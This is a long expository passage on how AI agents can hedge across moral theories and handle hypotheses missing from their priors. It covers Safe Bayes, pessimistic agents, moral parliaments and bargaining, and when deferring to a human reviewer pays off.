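Innes and colleagues give their agent a great deal of help. They assume an expert who understands the whole problem and always gives sincere, competent and relevant advice. They also assume that the agent's initial concepts are incomplete but never wrong, and that each decision stands alone. Even with this help, the agent can't find out which earlier crops had the fungus. Such an expert could tell Carey's agent that a is really two actions. The agent could then work out that it had always performed a⁻ itself, but its record of the person's choices would still not distinguish the two actions.

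The agent also needs a trigger for asking for help, which could be low situational confidence. REVOIR, the 2026 procedure for language models, can add new candidates during a conversation, but only ones that the language model generates.

A hypothesis added late also needs a starting probability. Suppose the designer of the tidying robot sees 60 yeses in 100 answers and adds C, which predicts 60%. Those answers favour C over A by about 35,000 to 1, so C would become more probable than A even from a prior of one in a thousand. But the designer chose C because it fitted those answers, so counting them again as evidence overstates its support. Testing C on new answers would be safer.

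### Very wide priors

A designer could also try to include every possible hypothesis in the prior from the start. The best-known attempt is the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It covers every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and gives more weight to those with shorter programs.

A wide prior requires only modestly more evidence, because the odds in favour of a better predictor grow exponentially. If C started at one in a million, it would typically become as probable as A after about 132 answers. The robot would typically have stopped asking about the papers well before that.

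Computation is a much greater obstacle. No program can calculate the universal prior exactly, so any real system has to use an approximation, which will have gaps of its own.

Even when a prior's support includes the truth, the posterior can fail to converge to it. If each observation has finitely many possible outcomes and the hypotheses are about their chances, the posterior converges to the truth exactly when the truth is in the prior's support. Belot explains that this result fails when there are infinitely many outcomes. For any two hypotheses, some prior then includes the first in its support but yields a posterior that concentrates on the second when the first is true. Priors with full support that are typical in the topological sense fail for typical hypotheses, although statisticians know how to construct some that always succeed. Their rule of thumb is that full support is enough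 for models with finitely many parameters but not for infinite-dimensional ones.

A wide prior also admits the absurd explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann described, which no observation of behaviour can rule out. Widening the prior makes it more likely to include the truth, but also makes it harder to detect when the truth is missing. Bobu and colleagues point out that in a rich set of hypotheses, some hypothesis will usually explain any single demonstration, so a real gap in the set looks like slight noise. The robot then needs many varied demonstrations to find that no single hypothesis explains them all.

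### A catch-all hypothesis

Another option is to reserve some probability, perhaps 1%, for the possibility that none of the listed hypotheses is true. Such a catch-all can gain probability only if it has a likelihood, and "none of the above" does not predict anything in particular. The designer has to supply a prediction, and the result depends on which one they choose. Suppose the tidying robot starts with 1% on the catch-all and divides the rest evenly between A and B. After 60 yeses in 100 answers:

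| What the catch-all predicts | Evidence for it against A | Its new probability |
|---|---|---|
| A yes half the time | 4,700 to 1 in favour | 99% |
| Any yes-rate from 0 to 100%, all equally likely | 4,300 to 1 in favour | 99% |
| A yes 90% of the time | about a billion to 1 against | almost zero |

The vaguer predictions work well here because A and B both fit badly. They fail if a listed hypothesis is wrong but still predicts the answers well. Suppose the owner says yes 80% of the time, as A predicts, but has an unlisted objective under which the papers matter. With every 20 answers, a catch-all that predicts a yes half the time becomes about 47 times less likely relative to A. The robot becomes sure of A, much as Carey's agent became sure of its own model.

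A catch-all also doesn't specify what the robot should do. To decide whether to throw out the papers, the robot needs to know what they are worth if neither A nor B is right. An unlisted moral theory raises the same difficulty. The designer could assume the worst listed value, −10, and hold the catch-all at 3% whatever the evidence. With an owner who errs 2% of the time, the incentive to defer would then never fall below 10 × 0.03 − 0.2 = 0.1. The robot would always ask, even if A were right, unless the disutility of each question exceeded the incentive. Holding the catch-all fixed therefore replaces Bayesian updating with a rule that the robot should keep asking.

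### Learning more slowly

Grünwald and van Ommen leave the list of hypotheses alone and make the agent learn less from each observation. They raise the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the agent learns nothing. The Safe Bayesian method chooses η from the data by testing how well the belief formed from earlier observations predicts each new one. It scores individual hypotheses drawn from that belief rather than their blended prediction, because the blend's good performance caused ordinary Bayes to go wrong in the regression experiments.

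In one of those experiments, the learner had 100 data points and could fit curves of up to degree 50. Safe Bayes chose a learning rate η of about 0.4 and predicted very well, while the ordinary Bayesian learner fit the noise. When the model was correct, Safe Bayes did hardly any worse than the ordinary method. Grünwald and van Ommen had first considered learning η by Bayes' rule, but the learner still updated much too fast. They leave to further study whether ordinary Bayes fails in the same way on real data.

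A learning rate of 0.4 would mainly delay the tidying robot's certainty about A. The log odds in favour of A would rise at 0.4 times the usual rate, so the robot would typically stop asking after about 110 answers instead of 45. It would still end up certain of A, because slower learning doesn't add C to the objectives it considers. It would also learn less from a refusal, which would cut the odds in favour of A by a factor of about 5 instead of 49. Since refusals and earlier answers lose weight in the same proportion, it would still take five refusals after 200 answers to make B more probable than A.

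### Planning for the worst case

An agent can also hold a set of priors and choose the action whose lowest expected value across the set is highest. *For Bayesians, rational modesty requires imprecision* (2015) argues that Belot's charge that Bayesians are arrogant does not extend neatly to agents with such imprecise beliefs, and counts this in favor of imprecision. Benavoli and colleagues mention that a system that learns how a person values actions directly from their choices could learn such a worst-case score.

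Suppose the tidying robot's priors range from even odds to 1,000 to 1 in favour of B. After 100 typical answers, the posterior from the most pessimistic prior still gives B a probability of about 14%, so the robot keeps asking. It stops after about 124 answers, because by then even that posterior strongly favours A. If the designer also includes a prior that gives B a probability of 1, no evidence can improve the worst case, so the robot never stops asking. The designer has to choose a set between these extremes, but no set of priors over only A and B will include C.

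Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter developed this approach in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent considers enough of its most probable models of the world to cover a chosen share of its belief, then picks the plan with the best worst-case result across those models. It can also defer to a human mentor. They proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause an event of a kind that has never happened before, even if its designers cannot specify which events worry them. The set of models must include one that matches the real world until such an event occurs and predicts no reward afterwards. Experience can't rule that model out in advance, so the agent avoids the event.

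The agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and it defers to the mentor less and less often. But the proof assumes that the true model is among those the agent considers. Pessimism therefore protects people from an agent that has not yet identified the true model, but this guarantee does not hold if the agent's prior excludes that model.

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, relaxes that assumption. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, which can describe some aspects of the world and leave the rest open. The agent plans for the worst case in whatever the hypothesis leaves open. A hypothesis might be that the owner accepts between 50% and 70% of offers to tidy, and that the papers could be worth anything from −10 to 10. Objective C fits this hypothesis even though the designer never thought of it. The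 worst case for throwing the papers out is −10, so the robot would ask first.

A partial description of the world is much easier to get right than a complete one, but it gives a weaker guarantee. If the agent can learn its hypotheses and the true world fits one of them, then in the long run the agent does about as well as that hypothesis guarantees in the worst case. A vague hypothesis guarantees very little. The basic theory also assumes that the agent knows its reward function and is unsure only about the world, so a designer would have to extend it to cover an unknown objective. And an agent that plans with sets of probabilities may refuse free information, as Neth warned, which is a problem for a machine that is supposed to learn from people.

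## How an agent hedges across moral theories and what could change its credences

People can know every relevant fact about a choice and still not know what they ought to do. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows what the money can do, but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. Philosophers model her uncertainty as a credence in each of several moral theories. Each theory gives each option a choiceworthiness score, which measures how strongly the theory favours that option. Alice then needs a rule for combining the scores and a way to learn whether her credences should change.

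### Following one theory or averaging over several

Suppose Alice has a credence of 0.6 in theory T1 and 0.4 in theory T2, and must choose between three options:

| Option | Score under T1 | Score under T2 | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| b | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| c | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The simplest rule, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory, is to act on the theory one finds most probable. Under this rule, Alice chooses a. The main alternative is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means multiplying each score by the credence in its theory and adding up the results. Under this rule, she chooses b, because b is worth 3 less than a under T1 but 7 more under T2. She would need a credence above 0.7 in T1 to choose a. A reward-uncertain agent does the same calculation over its possible objectives.

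Newberry and Ord (2021) note in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* that My Favourite Theory is easy to apply and never requires comparing scores across theories. Its main weakness is that the answer depends on how one counts theories. Suppose Alice learns that T1 comes in two slightly different versions, which score these options identically, and gives each a credence of 0.3. T2 is now her favourite at 0.4, so she switches from a to b, although she has learned nothing that bears on the choice.

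Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended a refined form of the rule in 2014, would count the two versions as one theory only if Alice were certain that she would never face a choice where the versions differed. MacAskill and colleagues reply that real people would then have hardly any credence in their favourite theory. They imagine someone with 2% credence in utilitarianism, which holds that the best act is the one that produces the most total wellbeing. She divides the other 98% equally among 98 versions of prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off. Under the rule, she must follow utilitarianism even when the act it recommends is wrong according to all 98 versions.

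Choosing the option most likely to be right gives the same answer however an agent counts the theories, but it ignores how much is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues describe Susan, who thinks it equally likely that the welfare of chimpanzees matters a great deal and that it doesn't matter at all. Two of her options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while a third is slightly wrong on both. They think she should take the third, even though she is certain that it is wrong.

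Expected choiceworthiness gives that answer, but it can be too sensitive to stakes. Suppose Alice gives a credence of one in a thousand to a theory on which c scores 10,000 and the other options score zero. This adds 10 to c's expected choiceworthiness, so c easily beats b. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Newberry and Ord's example is a theory on which killing any insect is as bad as killing a person, which could dominate the decisions of someone who hardly believes it.

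### Scores without a common scale

The calculation for Alice assumes that a point under T1 is worth the same as a point under T2. If a theory ranks all options, including gambles, and its ranking satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility, numerical scores can represent that ranking. But the ranking does not fix the zero point or the unit of the scores. T1's scores could equally be 100, 70 and 20, since every comparison within the theory would stay the same. The expected choiceworthiness of a would then be 60 and that of b only 44.8, so Alice would choose a. Multiplying T1's scores by any factor above about 1.56 changes her choice.

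Two theories can agree on a comparison without that agreement giving them a consistent common unit. Utilitarians and prioritarians, for instance, agree that saving two people with identical lives is twice as good as saving one. MacAskill and colleagues consider a drug that gives people nine more years, and a version of prioritarianism that values a life at the square root of its length. Each extra person saved is worth 9 to the utilitarian at any age. To the prioritarian, each is worth √25 − √16 = 1 if the people are 16, but only about 0.54 if they are 64. If we equate the two theories' values for saving a person, one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units in the first case and about 17 in the second.

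The choice of scale can decide a practical question. Suppose someone believes that human welfare matters 10,000 times as much as animal welfare, but has some credence in the view that the two matter equally. On that view, either animals matter far more than the person thought, or humans matter far less. MacAskill and colleagues apply both versions to a choice between eating chicken and eating vegetarian food. With their numbers, a credence of about 0.9% in equality is enough to rule out the chicken if equality raises the value of animals, but the credence would have to be about 99% if equality lowers the value of humans. They regard the two versions of equality as different theories and think a person may have credence in either.

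When theories share no scale, an agent can try to make each theory's influence depend only on its credence. Ted Lockhart proposed treating every theory's best option as equally good and its worst as equally bad. MacAskill and colleagues argue that only equalising the variance of the scores gives each theory equal influence. This means subtracting each theory's average score and dividing by its standard deviation, 3.3 for T1 and 2.9 for T2. Weighted by credence, the results are 0.26 for a, 0.67 for b and −0.92 for c, so Alice chooses b whatever units the theories started in. For theories that only rank options, MacAskill and colleagues use the Borda rule, which scores each option by how many others it beats and also leads Alice to choose b.

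Normalising scores lets an option that nobody would choose affect the decision. Suppose Alice could also choose a dreadful option, d, which scores 0 under T1 and −100 under T2. The standard deviation of T2's scores rises to about 45, so the gap of 7 between a and b under T2 now has little weight, and she switches to a. One could normalise over every decision a person might face instead of over the available options, but would then have to specify all those decisions.

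### Parliaments and bargains

Bostrom (2009) suggested a different way to share influence, as a metaphor rather than an exact account. Each theory sends delegates to an imagined parliament in proportion to the agent's credence in it, and the agent does what the parliament decides. Newberry and Ord specify a procedure. The delegates negotiate and vote in the belief that a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the vote. Since even a small minority might win such a lottery, the others have reason to offer it a compromise. In fact the option with the most votes wins, so an option with hardly any support cannot win by luck.

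In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a view on which only human welfare counts, which favours the pie. The rest of her credence is divided among three views that count animal welfare or forbid pork. Under My Favourite Theory, she would choose the pie, while the clams are the option most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

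The parliament finds no compromise in Alice's case. If the 60 delegates for T1 vote for a and the 40 for T2 vote for b, the imagined lottery is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.8 under T1. Option b is worth only 7 under T1, so T1's delegates reject it, and a wins by 60 votes to 40. T2's delegates could get b by trading votes if the parliament were also deciding a matter that T1's delegates cared about more.

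Newberry and Ord see it as an advantage that a parliament can choose compromises that expected choiceworthiness never would. Suppose two theories have equal credence, each has a favourite option that scores 1 under it and 0 under the other, and a compromise scores 0.45 under both. No common scale or change of credences makes the compromise best in expectation. But their own procedure probably would not choose it either, because delegates who judge lotteries by their average value would prefer an even lottery between the two favourites, which is worth 0.5 under each theory.

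A delegate's power comes only from credence, so a theory with a credence of one in a thousand cannot dominate the decision, however high the stakes are under that theory. Newberry and Ord admit that this has a drawback. If three equally probable theories rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A person who decides such matters one at a time can end up with a series of choices that every theory ranks below some other series. Deciding everything at once would avoid this, but nobody could do it in practice.

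Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the parliament with the mathematics of bargaining. With two theories, their rule picks the option, or lottery over options, that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

Here u₁ and u₂ are the scores under the two theories, and p₁ and p₂ are the credences in them. The disagreement point, (d₁, d₂), consists of the scores each theory would get without a deal. Multiplying T1's scores by ten multiplies every product by the same factor, so the ranking of options stays the same. Splitting a theory into identical copies doesn't change the ranking either.

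The disagreement point is hard to choose, because the theories do not really bargain and there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. One natural candidate is each theory's lowest score over all the options, which is 2 for T1 and 0 for T2. Alice should then choose b. A second candidate uses the lowest score after leaving out any option that is worse than some other option under both theories, which excludes c and raises T1's lowest score to 7. She should then hold a lottery with a 60% chance of a. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse overall than at least one version of expected choiceworthiness.

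Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, propose a disagreement point, or default outcome if no bargain is reached, for people dividing up money under moral uncertainty. Each theory is allotted a share in proportion to the person's credence in it, and that share is spent as the theory recommends unless a bargain would be better according to every theory. In their example, Jane has 60% credence in a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and 40% in one that favours local soup kitchens. If each theory assigns a value of 5 to a dollar given to its preferred charity and 1 to a dollar given to the other, the expected value of a dollar is 3.4 for deworming and 2.6 for soup, so Jane maximises expected choiceworthiness by giving everything to deworming. Kaczmarek and colleagues would have her split the money 60 to 40, which they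 find more intuitive and which resembles how some large philanthropists divide their giving.

Their rule departs from the split when acting on one theory would undermine the other. Suppose one theory favors funding fertility treatment and an equally probable one favors funding contraception. The effects of spending half the money on each would cancel out, but both theories assign some value to bed nets, so the bargain is to spend all the money on those.

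### What could count as evidence

All these rules take the credences as given. A robot that is learning what its owner wants can revise its credences because its model of the owner gives the probability of each action under each objective. A moral theory provides no such likelihoods, so without further assumptions an agent cannot use Bayes' rule to revise its credence in the theory. Utilitarianism may imply that it is right to kill one person to save ten, but it does not predict that anyone will do so, or even that anyone will think it right. Two people can agree on every observable fact and still disagree about T1 and T2.

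The missing assumption has to link moral truth to something a person can observe, such as considered judgements, the testimony of others, or arguments. MacAskill and colleagues use the term "moral information" for anything that ought to change one's credence in a fundamental moral proposition, and they try not to commit themselves to a theory of how it does so. In their worked examples, the link is a single number, r, the probability that the balance of philosophical argument favours the correct view. If the arguments turn out to favour T1, and p was the credence in it beforehand, the new credence is

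pr / [pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)]

If r is 80% and the arguments favour T1, Alice's credence in T1 rises from 0.6 to 0.86, and she switches from b to a. If they favour T2 instead, her credence in T1 falls to 0.27, and she stays with b.

There is a good case for assuming that moral judgements and arguments carry some information about what is true. People change their moral views in response to arguments, often with apparent justification. MacAskill and colleagues mention those who once thought that giving away much of their money was admirable but optional and now think it obligatory. Someone who denied that judgements and arguments carry any information would have to keep their initial credences for life, and would have trouble defending them, since they presumably came from earlier judgements and arguments. The link to the truth need not be strong, because a judgement is evidence as long as people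 are more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false.

It is much harder to say how strong the link is. Researchers can test a human model by giving people known goals and recording what they do, but they can't test moral judgement this way because there are no moral questions whose answers people know independently of moral judgement. MacAskill and colleagues suggest looking at how often past study has changed one's mind. But this measures how far arguments move people, which may differ from how reliably they move people towards the truth. Christian Tarsney pointed out to them that frequent changes of mind might just be a sign of overconfidence.

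The judgements may also share a source. Ten independent judgements that each favour T1 by 1.5 to 1 together favour it by about 58 to 1, but if all ten come from the same upbringing, they may provide little more evidence than one judgement would.

Some philosophers think evolution is a shared source that undermines the link altogether. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain the reasoning with a pill. Suppose you believe baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief could still be true, but you have lost your reason for holding it. In Bayesian terms, you would have had the belief whether or not it was true, so having it is no evidence that it is true. According to debunking arguments, natural selection shaped our values in a similar way, because it favoured whatever helped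 our ancestors reproduce.

Some of these arguments would only shift credence from one moral theory to another. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, for example, argue that evolution undermines egoism but not impartial benevolence. Sharon Street and Richard Joyce defend broader versions, which would leave no moral judgement as evidence for any independent moral truth. Dale and Saad stress that all such arguments are extremely controversial, but add that they can affect how confident we should be even if they are unsound. If Alice thought a judgement was 80% reliable and now sees an even chance that it is no better than a coin flip, she should treat it as 65% reliable.

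### If moral truths are necessary

Many philosophers hold that basic moral truths are necessary. If cruelty for its own sake is wrong, it would have been wrong however the world had turned out. This is a problem for Bayesian learning because the standard theory spreads probability over the ways the world might be. A necessary truth holds in all of them, so it has probability one, and a necessary falsehood has probability zero. If T1 is true, Alice's credence in it should have been one from the start, and no evidence could have changed it. She also can't use possible worlds where T2 is true to work out how likely an argument would be under T2, because there are no such worlds.

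The same problem arises in mathematics. A mathematician may be 90% confident in an unproved conjecture about whole numbers, and more confident after a computer has checked a billion cases, even though the conjecture, if true, is necessarily true. It seems wrong to call the mathematician irrational, so many philosophers allow credences in anything a thinker has not yet been able to rule out, including things that are in fact impossible. On this view, Alice's credence of 0.6 makes sense, and arguments can change it.

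This reply leaves room for moral learning, but Good's theorem and Berk's theorem no longer automatically apply, because both assume an agent whose probabilities respect logic, and this agent is uncertain about necessary truths. Mathematicians can also eventually settle many conjectures by proof and learn whose hunches were reliable. Moral philosophers have no comparable method, so the reliability r in Alice's calculation remains largely a matter of judgement.

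The objection has less force if moral truth depends on people's attitudes. Dale and Saad describe Street's constructivism, on which the moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would yield when applied to people's actual moral attitudes. Those attitudes could have been different, and a survey could reveal them, so ordinary observations would bear on moral questions. One would still have to decide which procedure is right.

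### What moral information is worth

Given a link, an agent can calculate the value of learning more before acting. If Alice could learn for certain which theory is right, there is a 0.6 chance she would choose a and a 0.4 chance she would choose b, for an expected value of 8.8. Acting now is worth 7, so the information is worth 1.8. Arguments that are 80% reliable are worth about 0.88. Arguments less than about 61% reliable are worth nothing, because she would choose b whichever theory they supported.

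MacAskill and colleagues apply the same method to a foundation with $10 million to give away. It could fund malaria prevention, which buys a year of healthy human life for every $100, or 100,000 years in all. It could also campaign for farms to keep hens out of cages. The director is 99% sure that this has no moral value, but gives 1% credence to the view that improving one hen's life for a year is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. On that view the campaign would be worth 3.8 million human years, so its expected value is 38,000. The director should therefore choose malaria prevention, but would gain from studying the question first:

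| Reliability of philosophical argument | Value of consulting it, in healthy human years |
|---|---|
| 100% | 37,000 |
| 90% | about 23,000 |
| 75% | about 3,000 |
| 70% | 0 |

At $100 a year, certainty would be worth $3.7 million. Arguments in favour of the hens that were 90% reliable would raise the director's credence from 1% to only 8.3%, but that is enough to change the grant. If reliability were below about 73%, no argument could change it. The result is therefore very sensitive to reliability, which nobody knows how to measure. It also relies on a common scale, since MacAskill and colleagues stipulate that a year of human life has the same value on both views.

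A rule that avoids comparing theories cannot use this scale. Alice's 1.8 comes from adding a score under T1 to a score under T2, and bargaining was meant to make that kind of addition unnecessary. The Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing*, an essay on internal bargaining, lists as an open question whether bargaining can account for the value of moral information.

### Artificial agents that use these rules

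Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained simple artificial agents to hedge between moral theories. The agents move around small grids based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to hit several people. In one version an agent can push a large man into its path, divert it towards two other people, or do nothing. One theory is utilitarian and counts every harm. The other is deontological, meaning that it judges actions by rules, and counts only harms the agent causes:

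| | Push the man | Divert the trolley | Do nothing, with X people on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological score | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Moral philosophers usually score whole options, but these agents take many small steps, and the value of each step depends on what they do next. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore score an action under each theory by what will follow if the agent keeps compromising between theories. Assuming that the agent would make only utilitarian choices from then on would make the utilitarian score too high.

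"Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty" compares two voting systems. One is Nash voting, which gives each theory the same budget to spend on votes for or against actions and weights those votes by the theory's credence. A voting policy for each theory is trained to get the outcomes the theory favors. When there is only one decision, each policy spends its whole budget, so the theory with the higher credence wins, however little it has at stake. In a trolley problem, the agent almost never diverts the trolley, although that is the natural compromise. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row without knowing the stakes of the second, the policies sometimes learned to save votes for later.

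Variance voting uses normalised scores, which leaves no room for tactical voting. Agents using it diverted the trolley when the two credences were fairly close, and they accounted for how many people were at risk. But adding a "doomsday" action that would harm a great many people, and that neither theory would ever favour, made them do nothing in many cases where they would otherwise have diverted it. Nash voting did not have this problem. Ecoffet and Lehman do not recommend one system over the other, and they suspect that theorems about the limits of voting rule out a perfect one.

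In all these experiments, the designer sets the credences and the agent never changes them. Ecoffet and Lehman show how to train an agent under many different credences, so that the designer can adjust them later without retraining. If the agent's credences and the scale of each theory stay constant, variance voting amounts to maximising one weighted sum of the theories' scores, so the agent has no more reason to defer to people than a reward-uncertain agent has once it has finished learning.

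*Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) considers utilitarian and contractualist ways of compromising, and *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) concerns agents that decide on the basis of moral reasons. Dale and Saad favour a parliamentary approach for AI systems and suggest ways to develop and test it. Ecoffet and Lehman leave open how an agent could revise its own credences from experience. Designers of such an agent would have to specify how reliable moral judgements and arguments are, and an agent that assumes 70% reliability could draw very different conclusions from one that assumes 90%.

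## Hedging when the correct moral theory is not on the list

Alice divides her credence between two moral theories, T1 and T2, and every rule for combining their scores assumes that one of them is correct. Suppose instead that the correct theory is T3, which nobody has stated yet, perhaps because it counts harm to beings that T1 and T2 both ignore.

| Option | T1 | T2 | Expected choiceworthiness at credences of 0.6 and 0.4 | T3, the unlisted truth |
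|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| b | 7 | 7 | 7 | −20 |
| c | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Alice maximises expected choiceworthiness and picks b, the worst thing she could do. She should have picked c.

### Why no credences select the right option

T1 and T2 each put b 5 points above c, so b's weighted average is also 5 points above c's, whatever credences Alice has in the two theories. Stretching the scale of either theory changes the size of this margin but never its sign.

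Carey's faulty agent had the same problem, because no order could reverse a ranking that all its hypotheses shared. That result concerned the effect of evidence, but Alice's problem arises before she has seen any evidence, so a sound way to revise her moral credences would not prevent it.

Changing the rule doesn't help either. The table shows what each rule chooses for Alice and how the choice scores under two possible truths. The first is T3, and the second scores a, b and c at 3, 7 and 2.

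| Rule | Choice | If the truth is 0, −20, 4 | If the truth is 3, 7, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | b | −20 | 7 |
| Equal variance, or the Borda rule | b | −20 | 7 |
| My Favourite Theory | a | 0 | 3 |
| Moral parliament | a | 0 | 3 |
| Bargaining from each theory's lowest score | b | −20 | 7 |
| Bargaining after excluding c | a with a 60% chance, otherwise b | −8 | 4.6 |

The parliament can't choose c because Newberry and Ord give delegates only to theories in which the agent has some credence, and all of Alice's delegates prefer b to c. Delegates may propose new options while they negotiate, but they will back one only if it does well under T1 or T2. In Bostrom's parliament, even the delegates of a theory with 10% credence can trade votes to win on the issues that matter most under that theory, but an unlisted theory has no delegates. Bargaining also always favours b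 over c, because the quantity it maximises rises whenever an option does better under both theories.

Under T3, following the favourite theory beats the hedge by 20, but this depends on the numbers chosen. If T3 had scored a at −20 and b at 0, the hedge would have won by 20. Gustafsson, who once defended the favourite-theory rule, raises a separate objection in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*. He argues that over a sequence of choices the rule can lead to results that are worse in expected moral value according to every theory the person has any credence in. The Borda rule and variance normalisation share this problem.

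Alice's theories might all be wrong, but that is no reason to do the opposite of what they recommend, since a theory she can't state could recommend anything. This holds even if, as she might answer, T3 has just shown that agreement among her theories is weak evidence for what they recommend.

### When the truth lies between the listed theories

Hedging does much better in the right-hand column of the table. The correct theory there scores the options at 3, 7 and 2. It isn't on Alice's list either, but its scores are 0.3 times T1's plus 0.7 times T2's, and both of those theories are on the list. This could happen if T1 counts one kind of value and T2 another, when both matter. Hedging leads Alice to b, which is correct, while following her favourite theory leads her to a. Her credences don't have to match the true weights, because b is best for any weight on T1 below 0.7.

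If the truth is some mixture of the listed theories, an option also falls short of the best by no more than its larger shortfall under T1 or T2, because the best score under a mixture is never higher than the same mixture of each theory's best score. The shortfalls for b are 3 and 0, so choosing b leaves Alice at most 3 below the best score. The limit is 7 for a and 8 for c.

Alice never believes in a mixture of T1 and T2, but she acts as though she did, because expected choiceworthiness is a mixture of the two theories weighted by her credences. In this respect, a hedging agent is better off than the earlier learner, which kept becoming almost certain that the yes-rate was 0.2 or 0.8 when it was 0.5.

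This protection holds only when the true theory is a mixture of the theories on Alice's list. For T1 and T2, this follows from Farkas's lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities. If the true scores are not a mixture of T1's and T2's scores with nonnegative weights, up to a change of scale or zero point, then T1 and T2 both rank some pair of options, or of lotteries over them, in the opposite order from the true theory. Alice may never face that pair, but if she does, hedging between T1 and T2 will lead her to choose the worse option.

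A longer and more varied list allows more mixtures, which is a good reason to include theories that seem unlikely. But if every listed theory gives no weight to the same kind of harm, every mixture of them also gives it no weight.

### Learning from other people's moral judgements

The agents that Ecoffet and Lehman trained had fixed credences, so they couldn't become falsely confident. Concentration of credence becomes a problem only if an agent updates on human judgements or arguments.

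In the calculation that MacAskill and colleagues use, an argument that is 80% reliable multiplies T1's odds by four if it favours T1 and divides them by four if it favours T2. The calculation assumes that one of the two theories is correct. If T3 is correct and the arguments favour T1 and T2 equally often, Alice is in the same position as the learner with rates of 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose that 12 of the first 20 arguments favour T1. Her odds for T1 rise from 1.5:1 to 384:1, and she stops hedging and does a. A later run of arguments could make her just as sure of T2, but she never chooses c.

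Becoming overconfident happens to help her here, because a is less bad than b under T3. In general, though, it removes the protection hedging gave her against the mixtures, with no benefit to offset the loss.

A morally uncertain agent has a reason to defer to people only if it also thinks that somebody may know better than it does. As Arbital points out, an agent whose moral uncertainty has no connection with anything people do has no reason to wait for them.

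People usually know what they want for dinner, but they may be as unsure as the agent about which moral theory is true. Suppose the agent lets a person choose between a and b, and the person identifies the right theory with probability r. If the agent's credences are 0.6 and 0.4, deferring is worth 4.2 + 4.6r, while choosing b without asking is worth 7. Deferring is therefore better if the person is right 95% of the time (8.57), but not if they are right 60% of the time (6.96). The person may also have read the same philosophers as the agent's designers, in which case their opinion adds less than you would expect from r.

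An agent has even less reason to ask a person which of its listed theories is correct when it can hedge well between them. If b scored 0 under T1 instead of 7, the agent would gain 2.8 from finding out, instead of 1.8.

Dale and Saad doubt that people are a reliable source of moral guidance. They point to sociopaths and sadists, and think humanity's record suggests that an AI system aligned with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one. Experts also disagree with one another, and some, such as specialists in evolutionary debunking arguments, often say little about what follows in practice. The barley grower that Innes and colleagues built could rely on an adviser who understood the whole problem, but nobody can fill that role in ethics.

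Dale and Saad nevertheless want people to be able to correct an AI system's mistakes, because we don't know what the right values are and can expect to understand the question better later. This differs from the off-switch game, where the owner already has the missing information. An agent could accept Dale and Saad's reason even if it thought that nobody alive knew more about morality than it did, provided it also expected people to learn something it would otherwise miss.

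### A reviewer who can overrule the hedge

Suppose a reviewer can look at Alice's choice before she acts and replace b with c. The review lowers the score by 0.1. Assume for now that the reviewer always recognises when c would be better.

If Alice has credence only in T1 and T2, the review is a waste. Under either theory the reviewer will leave b alone, so she expects to lose 0.1 by asking. Now let her reserve a probability ε for T3 and split the rest between T1 and T2 as before. If T3 is true, the reviewer turns a score of −20 into a score of 4, a gain of 24. Asking is therefore worthwhile if

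24ε > 0.1

or when ε is above about 0.4%.

If Alice instead put T3 into the hedge and did without the reviewer, she would switch from b to a only when ε rose above about 4.8%, and she would choose c only if she thought T3 more likely than not. With a reviewer, a reserve of less than half a percent is enough for her to end up doing c when c is right, and she still does b when one of the listed theories is right.

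A less reliable reviewer is a weaker resource. If the reviewer makes the wrong decision with the same probability whichever theory is true, mistaken interventions cost Alice 5 each under T1 and T2:

| Reviewer's error rate | Reserve for T3 that makes asking worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% |
| 2% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 2.7% |
| 20% | None |

At 20%, no reserve makes asking worthwhile, because T3 becomes likely enough for Alice to switch from b to a before it becomes likely enough to justify risking the reviewer's mistakes.

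Even in the top row, the reviewer has the difficult task of recognising that b is terrible when nobody has stated the theory that explains why. This is plausible, because people often object to a case long before anyone produces a principle that accounts for the objection. But a reviewer who thinks entirely in terms of T1 and T2 will approve b every time, and Alice will lose 0.1 without gaining any protection.

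### Scoring a theory nobody has stated

The figure of 24 came from T3's scores, which Alice doesn't have. As with the tidying robot, she can't use a catch-all hypothesis to work out what b would be worth if none of her theories is right.

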